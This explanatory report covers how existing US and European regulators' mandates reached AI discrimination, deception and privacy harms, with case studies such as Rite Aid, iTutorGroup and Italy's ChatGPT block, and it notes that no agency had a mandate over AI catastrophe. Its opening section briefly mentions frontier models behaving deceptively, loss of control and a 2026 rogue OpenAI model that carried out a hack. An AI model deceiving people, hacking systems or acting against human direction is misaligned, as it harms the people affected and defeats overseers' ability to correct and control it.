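# Existing regulators' mandates and the missing agency for AI catastrophe

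## What is a regulator's mandate, and what is missing for AI catastrophe?

A regulator's mandate is the set of subjects, parties and powers that the law assigns to it. When regulators in the United States and Europe began dealing with artificial intelligence, their mandates had been written for other purposes, but many of them covered uses of AI. For example, employment law still applies to a company that screens job applicants with software, and lending law still applies to a lender that scores borrowers with a neural network.

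No such law covered AI catastrophe, which means mass harm from AI. Two cases stand out. In one, an AI system gives someone the help they need to make a biological weapon. In the other, called loss of control, AI systems act against human direction and people cannot stop or correct them. Both cases concern frontier models far more than the narrow scoring tools that sort applicants. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

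The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, compares scoring tools with frontier models. The committee's staff could list harms that scoring tools had already caused. Amazon gave up an automated hiring system in 2015 after realizing that it excluded women, and a 2019 study found that a health care tool gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally at risk. For frontier models, the staff had research findings about deceptive behavior and help with biological and chemical weapons. They called the danger "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly existential. It looked less remote by July 2026. A rogue OpenAI model had carried out a hack, and a House bill proposed to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia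 reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

The mandate gap is the contrast between agencies with legal power over present AI harms and the absence of one with power over AI catastrophe. These are the main agencies on either side of it:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act.
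- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US laws against discrimination at work, including in hiring.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees lending and other financial services for households.
- The US Department of Justice prosecutes federal crimes and brings civil rights suits.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines and medical devices, some of which now contain AI.
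- Europe's data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, each in its own country.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive goods and technology.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models with their developers' consent.
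- The EU's AI Office receives reports of serious incidents from providers of the most capable models, a duty that LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* traces to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

### Statute, rule, guidance and enforcement

A US agency can do only what Congress allows in its enabling statutes, the laws that create the agency and give it powers. It has no general power to protect the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's 2022 statement that agencies "possess only the authority that Congress has provided." An official who sees a danger outside those statutes can warn people about it or ask Congress for a new law, but cannot fine anyone over it.

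The formula is a little too strict. In a separate note on statutory interpretation, the Congressional Research Service says that some agency actions stand without specific authorization, for example when Congress has long acquiesced in the practice. Congress also gives some powers to the president, who may delegate them to a chosen officer, as in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defense. A department head can often set up an office without asking Congress, though the office gains no power the department lacked. CAISI had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

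Three other things that people loosely call "regulation" rank below statutes, and they differ greatly in legal force. Credit law has an example of each. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a statute that only Congress can change, bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits, and entitles applicants to the specific reasons they were rejected.

Regulation B, which fills in the details of that Act, is a rule. A valid rule is as binding as a statute, but an agency must follow a set procedure to issue one. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes the usual steps: the agency publishes a proposal and names the legal authority for it, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), answers them, publishes the final text, and waits at least another 30 days before the rule takes effect.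 Repealing a rule requires the same procedure. A court can strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute. Congress exempted military and foreign affairs functions from these steps, so an agency acting on national security grounds can move much faster than one regulating loans.

Guidance is an agency's published reading of the law, such as a bulletin for lenders on how the duty to give reasons applies when a model made the decision. The 2023 joint statement by four agencies that existing law covers automated systems was no more binding than such a bulletin. As the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) explains, agencies can issue or revoke guidance without public comment. Companies often follow it anyway because it indicates what the agency is likely to punish. Courts sometimes consider what guidance does in practice, even if the agency calls it nonbinding.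 One federal appeals court agreed to review Environmental Protection Agency guidance that disclaimed any binding force, because it in fact required state officials to change the terms of pollution permits.

An enforcement case applies a statute or rule to one company. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) lists the usual outcomes: a warning, a fine, a court-supervised settlement, or a lawsuit. The decision also shows other companies how the agency reads the law, although agencies do not have to follow their own precedents as strictly as courts do. An agency can withdraw its guidance without changing the statutes, rules, or past decisions. If the CFPB withdrew all its bulletins on algorithms, the 1974 Act would still entitle rejected borrowers to reasons.

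### A test in four parts

To find out whether an agency has a mandate over some danger, one can put four questions to the law:

1. What harm does it cover?
2. Which parties does it bind?
3. At what moment may the agency act?
4. What may the agency order?

An agency has a full mandate over a danger only if the law gives it all four parts for that danger. A power to halt exports and a duty to report incidents do not form a mandate if they are in different laws, involve different agencies, and concern different harms.

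A law can attach duties to a use of AI, such as lending, to a model with certain properties, or to the company that builds it. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that laws on frontier AI should target the company, because rules on models and uses may miss the most worrying risks. The paper notes that US financial and insurance law already targets companies in markets where risky products change quickly.

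On the third question, a regulator can act before anyone is harmed if its statute allows it. A private plaintiff must show a concrete injury before a US court will hear the case, but Sharma and Rozenshtein point out that agencies can investigate and act on potential or systemic risks.

### The bank and the developer

Suppose a large bank rejects borrowers using a model so opaque that its own staff cannot explain the decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers this harm in two ways. If the model treats applicants worse because of their race or sex, the bank has discriminated. (Whether the Act also covers disparate impact, an unequal effect without proof of intent, is disputed.) Even if the model is fair, a bank that cannot give specific reasons for a refusal has broken the law. The CFPB therefore has a case without having to prove that the model is biased.

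The other parts of the mandate are also in place. The Act binds lenders, and the CFPB supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Its examiners may inspect such a bank before anyone complains, and each unexplained refusal of credit is a violation as soon as it happens. The CFPB can then order refunds and damages, restrict the bank's activities and impose penalties. It cannot require the bank to get approval for a credit model before using it, so even this mandate does not include licensing. Such powers were common enough in finance that *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey by the think tank Center for American Progress of old laws usable on AI, has a separate chapter on financial regulators.

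Suppose a developer tests a frontier model, honestly reports that it could help someone make a pathogen, and is about to release it anyway.

Section 5 of the FTC Act is the broadest of the consumer laws, though lawyers disagree about how broad it is. *The Risk And Reward Of Federal Approach To AI Regulation* (Devlin-Brown, Lauber and Andujar, 2025) describes the FTC's reach as mostly consumer fraud, while Sharma and Rozenshtein include privacy violations and discrimination. The statute's ban on unfair practices supports the wider view. But an honest developer has deceived nobody, and the test for unfairness depends on substantial injury to consumers, which describes an epidemic poorly. The FTC could argue that an epidemic qualifies, but Sharma and Rozenshtein note that courts increasingly want explicit words from Congress before an agency takes on a major question. Although the Justice Department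 can prosecute a person who builds a biological weapon, Devlin-Brown and colleagues call it "powerless" to write rules for the models themselves.

The second part of the test, which concerns the parties, is half met, and only in some states. A bank needs a charter to exist, but nobody needs federal permission to train a model. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, reports that California, New York and Illinois have begun to bind developers with frontier AI laws, but that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

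The two cases differ most in timing, because the useful time to act on AI is before release. In 2026 the federal government gained access to unreleased models, but only with the developers' agreement. In May, CAISI signed voluntary early-access agreements with several developers, according to the accounting firm EY. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the text rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also leans toward cybersecurity rather than catastrophe. Its section on frontier models, as printed in the Federal Register (2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in the lead, and the earliest deadlines listed in the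 Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concern the security of government and military networks.

No agency could forbid the release on the ground that the model might help make a pathogen. The Commerce Department did hold back frontier models in June 2026, but it used an export control order, under a law about what leaves the country. In October the president created a task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the task force's agreement with the leading developers a "nonbinding accord". Under it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December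 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord itself carries no penalty for a company that misses the date.

Older laws cover parts of the problem. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum by a legal research institute, names the Defense Production Act and the export control regulations among the more promising ones, but concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation". Members of Congress have since drafted such legislation, including three bills that had not passed as of early December 2026. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Under the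 SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the models, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organizations. Any of the three bills would supply, in one place, the parts missing from the developer's case.

### The claim in two strengths

The mandate gap may explain who did what about AI. The strong version of this explanation is that regulators acted where they had a mandate, and developers acted where nobody had one. Agencies would then issue the rules, orders and lawsuits against biased or deceptive AI, while companies would provide the safeguards against catastrophe through their own written policies on when a model is too dangerous to release. This explanation could hold even if the companies' safeguards are poor, and ARI reports that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them.

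The weak form holds that a mandate was one condition among several. An agency also needs money, people who understand the technology, and leaders who want to use its powers. Sharma and Rozenshtein warned in 2024 that a change of administration could turn an active AI regulator into a passive one without any change to its statute. Officials with no mandate over a danger may also stretch a related law to cover it. Devlin-Brown and colleagues saw room for that in February 2025, writing that the White House had broad national security authority over AI but no settled framework for using it.

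If the strong form is right, we would expect agencies with a full mandate over AI discrimination and deception to have kept using it in 2025 and 2026, and the government to have stayed out of frontier model releases until Congress passed a law. The weak form is consistent with an agency abandoning a mandate it still holds, and with a government using a law meant for something else to act on frontier models.

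## What did US law already let agencies do about AI discrimination and deception?

On April 25, 2023, the heads of the FTC, the CFPB and the EEOC and the chief of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division announced that the laws they enforced applied to automated systems as they did to other business practices. In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues traced unlawful bias to skewed training data, to models so opaque that even their developers may not know whether they are fair, and to designers who misjudge where their product will be used. They promised to use their powers "vigorously".

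The statement gave the agencies no new powers, and much of it listed earlier warnings. In the boldest of these, the FTC had told companies that they might break the FTC Act by deploying AI before taking steps to assess and reduce its risks. That duty would come close to regulating AI before deployment, and the FTC was deriving it from a ban on unfair and deceptive practices that Congress wrote in 1938. Each agency's powers depended on old statutes like that one, which differ in what an agency has to prove and what it can then order.

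### Section 5: deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act covers most industries, with exceptions for banks, federal credit unions and common carriers. It bans both deceptive and unfair practices, and each ban has its own legal test.

The FTC (1983) set out the test for deception in a letter to Congress. The agency must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The agency does not have to show that anyone was actually fooled. If a seller targets a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the question is how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim. Obvious exaggeration is legal because consumers don't take it seriously, but the FTC once refused to excuse a company that had advertised a television antenna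 as an "electronic miracle". That precedent is relevant to sellers of AI products.

A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. The company need not have lied or meant any harm. In its policy statement on unfairness, the FTC wrote that consumer injury can be enough by itself. Neither this test nor the test for deception mentions discrimination, so the FTC has to treat it as a kind of consumer injury. That makes its mandate over biased AI less secure than its mandate over false advertising for AI.

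The FTC has less power to punish than its reputation suggests. According to the FTC's (2025) overview of its authority, the agency can hold its own trial and order a company to stop, or ask a federal court for an injunction. A first violation of Section 5 carries no fine. The agency can seek civil penalties if a company breaks an FTC order or a rule, or knowingly does what the FTC has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else.

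The FTC also has difficulty getting refunds for consumers. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the agency had relied on to recover money in federal court, covers only injunctions. Slaughter (2022), in *Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter Joined by Chair Lina M. Khan*, told an open FTC meeting that courts could no longer use the section to make companies refund customers or give up unjust gains. The remaining route is slow because the FTC must win an administrative order, wait for the appeals to end, sue again, and show that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

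The FTC also could not easily write a rule for AI. To make a rule against an unfair or deceptive practice, it must have reason to believe the practice is prevalent and must offer hearings with some cross-examination. It opened a proceeding on commercial surveillance in 2022 but had not issued a rule on it by the end of the Biden administration.

### Credit: a refusal, step by step

Credit law gives an agency something more precise to prove. Suppose a woman applies for a credit card from a lender whose model draws on her bank records, her occupation and where she shops. The model scores her below the lender's cutoff, mainly because of her occupation, and the lender turns her down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B then apply as follows:

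1. The refusal is an "adverse action", so the lender owes her a written statement of reasons or a notice of how to get one. Closing her account or refusing to raise her limit would count too.
2. The lender has to work out which factors the model actually scored and which of them mattered most. It cannot just tell her that she missed a qualifying score or fell short of internal standards.
3. If nobody can read the model directly, the lender may use software that estimates the influence of each input. Such estimates only approximate the model. The lender must be able to check that they are accurate, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models.
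4. The lender writes the notice. The CFPB supplies a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, but ticking the nearest one is not enough. "Insufficient projected income" would probably be illegal here, even if the lender sincerely used occupation as a guide to future income. The notice has to give her occupation as the reason.
5. The lender need not explain why her occupation lowers the score. It must disclose the factor even if she would never have guessed that it counted.

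Regulation B or its official commentary already contained both the rule against vague scores and the duty to name the real factors. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) added that lenders cannot defend themselves by saying their technology is too complicated for them to understand. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which deals with the checklist, gives the examples about occupation and shopping. The CFPB also warned there that a lender can disclose a factor correctly and still break the law if using it amounts to discrimination. Occupation could easily be such a factor, since many occupations are mostly male or mostly female.

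If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to tell the applicant the credit score it relied on and the key factors that lowered the score, usually no more than four. This disclosure does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because a factor that lowered her score may not be why this lender refused her. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act binds only creditors, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including landlords, insurers and employers. Companies that compile the reports must follow reasonable procedures to keep them accurate, so a tenant-screening company whose matching software confuses two people with similar names can be liable without any showing of bias.

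The circulars were guidance, and the CFPB withdrew the 2022 one in May 2025. State attorneys general and bank regulators also enforce federal consumer finance law, so they could act on a bad notice too.

### Hiring and housing

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The EEOC can prove a violation by showing either that an employer intended to treat a group worse or that its practices had a disparate impact. In a disparate impact case, the agency first shows that a test or screening tool selects one group at a much lower rate than another. The employer then has to show that the tool is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused to use a less discriminatory tool that would have served as well.

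The EEOC's May 2023 guidance on AI and Title VII gave the example of a personality test scored by an algorithm and taken by 80 white applicants and 40 Black applicants. If 48 of the white applicants and 12 of the Black applicants advance, the selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the rate for Black applicants is half the rate for white applicants. Under an old rule of thumb, a ratio below four fifths suggests disparate impact. The EEOC cautioned that a ratio above that threshold does not make a tool lawful. It also told employers that they could be liable for a tool designed by an outside vendor.

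Comparing groups' average pass rates is less helpful under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The EEOC's 2022 guidance explained that an employer may break the law if its software screens out a person who could do the job with a reasonable accommodation. For example, a program that scores speech in video interviews may mark down an applicant with a speech impediment. This can still happen after a vendor adjusts the tool so that men and women pass at equal rates.

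The EEOC investigates, tries to settle, and can then sue a private employer for back pay, damages and changes to its practices, but it cannot impose fines. Title VII and the disability law cap most damages at between $50,000 and $300,000 per person, depending on the employer's size.

The EEOC's best-known AI case came under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that it rejected more than 200 qualified applicants this way. One of them found out by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only when she gave the more recent one. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing, but in August 2023 it agreed to pay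 $365,000, or at most about $1,800 for each rejected applicant, and to adopt new policies and training.

Lawyers widely called this the EEOC's first AI discrimination settlement, although the software, as the EEOC described it, only applied two age limits that a person had typed in and had learned nothing from data. The case would have been the same if a clerk had rejected the applications by hand. The settlement confirms that automating a discriminatory rule does not excuse it, but leaves open how the EEOC would fare in a case about a model that had learned a bias nobody intended. Private plaintiffs have gone further on that question. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a vendor of screening software could face claims as an agent of the employers who used it. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting that theory.

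In June 2022 the Justice Department alleged that Meta had violated the Fair Housing Act by using machine-learning algorithms that relied on traits such as race and sex to decide which Facebook users saw housing ads. Meta agreed to drop one of its ad-targeting tools and build a system to reduce the disparities. It also paid $115,054, the most the Act allowed. That amount was trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the important part of the settlement was the change to the ad system.

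### Deleted models and Rite Aid

The FTC's most original remedy is the model deletion order, which it uses on the reasoning that a company should not keep a model built with data it had no right to. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, to delete both the data and any algorithms derived from it.

The FTC next acted against Everalbum, a photo storage app, in 2021. It alleged that the company had turned on face recognition by default for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete the models it had developed from users' photos. Similar orders followed against Weight Watchers and the school platform Edmodo, both over children's data, and against Ring, a home camera maker, which also paid $5.8 million for refunds.

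The FTC sped up its use of deletion just as it was losing the power to recover money, and the timing was probably not a coincidence. Margot Kaminski, a law professor who pointed out the timing in a 2025 Jotwell review of two articles on the remedy, suggests that two commissioners may have been building a replacement for that power. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, who wrote one of the articles, thinks the remedy can survive the Supreme Court's ruling because deletion restrains future conduct and is not a payment. Courts have barely tested that argument, because Cambridge Analytica was defunct and did not contest its order, and the other companies settled.

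Wilf-Townsend is more worried that deletion is disproportionate. He describes the FTC's practice as a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a whole model must be deleted over a little unlawful data, even if that data added little to the model's value. He argues that neither the law nor the remedy's rationale would support deleting a large language model trained on an immense body of text. If he is right, the remedy works best against small, specialized models like Everalbum's and worst against frontier models. Christina Lee objects that deletion often fails to punish the wrongdoer, who may be elsewhere in the supply chain, and instead harms businesses that merely built on the model.

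The Rite Aid case was different because the FTC objected to how the company had used AI. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the pharmacy chain had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Two contractors helped it build a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor ones from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The system produced thousands of false matches, some to people whose pictures had been added after incidents thousands of miles away. Employees followed people around the store, searched them, called the police, or accused them in front of their families. False matches were more likely at stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods.

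The facts fit the unfairness test closely. A search or a public accusation is a substantial injury. Customers could not reasonably avoid it, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the cameras and discouraged its employees from doing so. The company also had little evidence of benefits that might outweigh the harm, because it had never tested the system's accuracy, asked either vendor about testing, or tracked errors. The racial disparity strengthened the case, but the FTC did not need to prove that anyone intended it.

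Rite Aid disputed the scale, describing a pilot in "a limited number of stores" that had ended more than three years earlier, according to a response quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. It still settled. The order barred it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside parties to do the same. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy at the time and paid no fine.

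The failures to test and monitor were central to the complaint, so the Rite Aid case is the closest the FTC came to enforcing its warning about deploying AI without assessing the risks. But the FTC acted three years after Rite Aid stopped using the facial recognition cameras.

### False claims about AI

Agencies brought far more cases over companies' claims about AI than over what the AI did. In September 2024 the FTC announced five such cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against schemes that sold online stores, or coaching on how to run them, by promising that AI would generate income. The FTC alleged that one of these, Ascend Ecom, had cost its customers at least $25 million. This is an old kind of fraud, and AI was mostly the sales pitch. A fourth case was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a robot lawyer.

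The fifth case, against a writing assistant called Rytr, was the only one that divided the commissioners. Rytr could generate detailed customer reviews from very little input, and the FTC alleged that this gave users the means to deceive. The two Republican commissioners dissented, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies and advisers tell investors, had a simpler task. It can fine a firm for a first violation, and under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 it can win some cases by proving only that the adviser was negligent. It also inspects advisers. In March 2024, the SEC announced its first cases over false claims about AI, against two advisers, Toronto-based Delphia and Global Predictions. Both settled on the same day without admitting the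 findings. According to the Delphia order, SEC examiners had caught the false claims in 2021, but the firm kept making them.

| Company | Agency and year | What it claimed | What the agency alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC, 2024 | AI used clients' own data to guide investments | It had not used the data | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | SEC, 2024 | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 |
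| DoNotPay | FTC, 2024 | Its AI could do the work of a lawyer | It never tested the output against a lawyer's | $193,000 and notices to past subscribers |
| IntelliVision | FTC, 2024 | Face recognition without racial or gender bias | It had no adequate evidence | No payment; claims need evidence |
| accessiBe | FTC, 2025 | AI tool makes any website accessible to disabled people | The tool did not do so | $1 million |
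| Workado | FTC, 2025 | AI-text detector is 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text | No payment; claims need evidence |

The FTC's case against IntelliVision shows how deception law can address bias indirectly. The FTC did not have to prove that the software treated anyone unfairly, only that the company had no good basis for saying it didn't. The weakness of this approach is that a vendor can avoid such a case by making no promises about bias.

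Lies to investors can bring heavier consequences. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contract workers in the Philippines did much of the work manually.

The FTC kept bringing deception cases under its new leadership. On March 30, 2026, it accused the dating site OkCupid of violating its privacy policy by giving a facial recognition company nearly three million user photos, along with location and demographic data, according to PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup*. The facts closely resembled those in Everalbum. The settlement lasts 20 years but carries no monetary penalty, according to HaystackID's *FTC's OkCupid action reframes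 AI training data as a consumer protection issue*. Also on March 30, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", though still an option. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* took the remark as a sign that the agency might stop using the remedy.

### How much enforcement was there?

Measured by the money collected, US law let agencies do little about AI discrimination and deception. The iTutorGroup settlement, DoNotPay's payment, Meta's penalty and the two SEC fines add up to about $1.07 million. That is less than one day of the FTC's budget, which the FTC (2025) told Congress was $425.7 million for the year. The total is a slightly unfair measure of the agencies, because Congress and the Supreme Court had limited what they could collect, and losing a model or a surveillance system can cost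 a company more than a fine would.

The mix of cases is harder to defend. The FTC has used the same Section 5 in more than 90 data security actions, by its own count in a February 2026 report cited in Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026). By early 2025 it had brought only one case over the unfair use of an AI system, against Rite Aid. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, had called Rite Aid one of many businesses secretly screening their customers with unproven tools, and hoped the case was "just the beginning of a trend" (EPIC, *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*, 2023). If there were many such businesses, nearly all of them went unpunished. Critics can also fairly say that the agencies chose easy targets, such as a hard-coded age limit, a robot lawyer that nobody had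 tested, and get-rich-quick schemes.

Defenders of the agencies argue that the old laws worked without new legislation, and the cases lend this considerable support. The newest statute behind those against Rite Aid, iTutorGroup, Meta, DoNotPay and Delphia is the Fair Housing Act of 1968. None of the companies escaped by arguing that a computer had made the decision. The view that existing law covers AI also outlasted a change of government. Ferguson told a House committee that he favored "[c]ircumspect and appropriate enforcement of existing laws" against fraud involving AI, a narrower ambition than that of the 2023 statement but one based on the same view.

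The argument that existing mandates were enough is much stronger for deception than for discrimination. An agency can prove that a claim is false by comparing the advertisement with the product. Proving that a machine-learning model has an unlawful disparate impact is harder, because the agency needs the applicants' data, some access to the model, statistical evidence, and a rebuttal to the employer's claim of business necessity. Legal authority to bring such cases against hiring and lending models was clearly not enough on its own, since no agency had won a court judgment this way by the end of 2025.

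After the change of administration, the FTC became less interested in discriminatory effects and in the use of personal information to train models, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*. The agency's AI work now consisted mainly of efforts to protect minors and cases about exaggerated claims.

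## How did privacy and child-protection law reach AI?

US agencies found AI easiest to police when a company had made a false claim about its product. European privacy law governs the use of people's data, so it applies whatever a company claims. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used this law to block Replika, an app that offers users an AI friend. The FTC began its study of such products more than two years later.

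### Why the GDPR covers AI models

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, regulates the "processing" of personal data, which means doing almost anything with information about an identifiable person. It never mentions artificial intelligence, but an AI developer processes personal data when it copies web pages containing people's names into a training set. A chatbot provider does so when it stores a conversation, or when its model answers a question about a living person. The regulation also binds companies outside the EU that offer services to people there or monitor their behavior.

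Anyone who processes personal data needs one of six lawful bases. Consent is one, but developers cannot ask everyone who appears on the web, so most rely on another, called legitimate interests. To use it, a company training a chatbot on public posts must show that its purpose is lawful, that it needs the posts for that purpose, and that the interests of the people who wrote them do not outweigh its own. It must also tell people what it is doing and let them object.

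The national authorities agree on common readings of the GDPR through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In a December opinion, the EDPB (2024) rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. That idea favored developers, since the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it, through extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant. The board also confirmed that legitimate interests can justify both developing and deploying a model. The lawyers Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues observed in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that companies welcomed this but had hoped for more practical help.

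Under the opinion, an authority can also order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the data or even the model, much as the FTC did with Everalbum. But if the developer has since made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier violation does not make later use unlawful.

### Fines and stop orders

A data protection authority can order a company to change how it uses personal data, or to stop using it, temporarily or permanently. For the most serious violations, it can also fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

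EU law also requires these authorities to be completely independent. Their members may not take instructions from anyone, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions of the job. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by cutting short its data protection supervisor's term. A change of government therefore affects a European privacy case much less than it affects an American one.

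These were the main European actions on AI:

| Company | Authority | Main grounds | Order or fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Italy, Greece and France, 2022; Netherlands, 2024 | No lawful basis for collecting faces from the web | €20 million from each of the first three, €30.5 million from the Dutch | Clearview denied that EU law applied to it |
| Replika | Italy, 2023 and 2025 | No lawful basis, inadequate age checks | Block, then €5 million | New inquiry into how the company trained its model |
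| OpenAI | Italy, 2023 and 2024 | No lawful basis for training, poor disclosure, unreported breach, no age checks | Block, then €15 million | Block lifted within a month; court annulled the fine in 2026 |
| Meta | Ireland, 2024 | Plan to train on public posts | Agreed pause | Training resumed in May 2025 with more safeguards |
| X | Ireland, 2024 | Training the Grok chatbot on users' posts | Court application | X agreed to stop for good |
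| DeepSeek | Italy, 2025 | Failure to show that it met GDPR requirements | Block | Still in force in March 2026 |

The fines were hard to enforce. Clearview, a US company, had collected billions of photos from websites to build a face search tool for the police. It had no office in Europe, and its chief lawyer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable". Britain's regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal ruled against the regulator the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator on that point in October 2025. Even companies with large European offices can delay payment for years by appealing. The privacy group noyb calculated that Ireland's authority had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on major companies, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*.

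Regulators changed more through orders and negotiations about the data itself. In June 2024 Ireland's data protection authority got Meta to pause its plan to train models on adults' public posts in the EU. When Meta resumed almost a year later, it had added clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on the model's output, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Irish authority took X to court in August 2024 and had X's agreement by September.

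By contrast, when the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 what data its chatbot collected, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante blocked the chatbot within days.

The Replika case concerned children as well as data. In 2023 the Garante objected that the app had no real age check and could send minors sexual replies. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, treats age verification as the most immediate test for companion apps after the later €5 million fine.

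### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable public model of its time, to paying ChatGPT users. Six days later, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. On March 30, the Garante issued an emergency order barring OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, citing the breach and doubts about the company's legal basis, transparency and age checks. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy.

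On April 11 the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to resume service in Italy, including explaining its use of data, naming a lawful basis for training, letting people object, and screening out young children. OpenAI published a privacy notice, gave people a way to keep their data out of training, and began asking Italian users to confirm their age. The service returned on April 28.

A privacy regulator kept a frontier model out of a country of nearly 60 million people for about four weeks. It acted within ten days of the breach and needed no new law. No US agency had used as strong a power against a chatbot already on the market.

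The Garante's power did not depend on what GPT-4 could do. OpenAI had published tests of whether the model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but the results were irrelevant to the Garante's order. A privacy notice, an objection form and an age check were enough to restore access. These changes left the model as capable as before, and they would have met the Garante's objections even if the tests had shown serious danger. The GDPR does require companies to assess high-risk processing in advance, but the assessment covers risks to people from the use of personal data. A developer that trained a model only on virus genomes would not be processing personal data.

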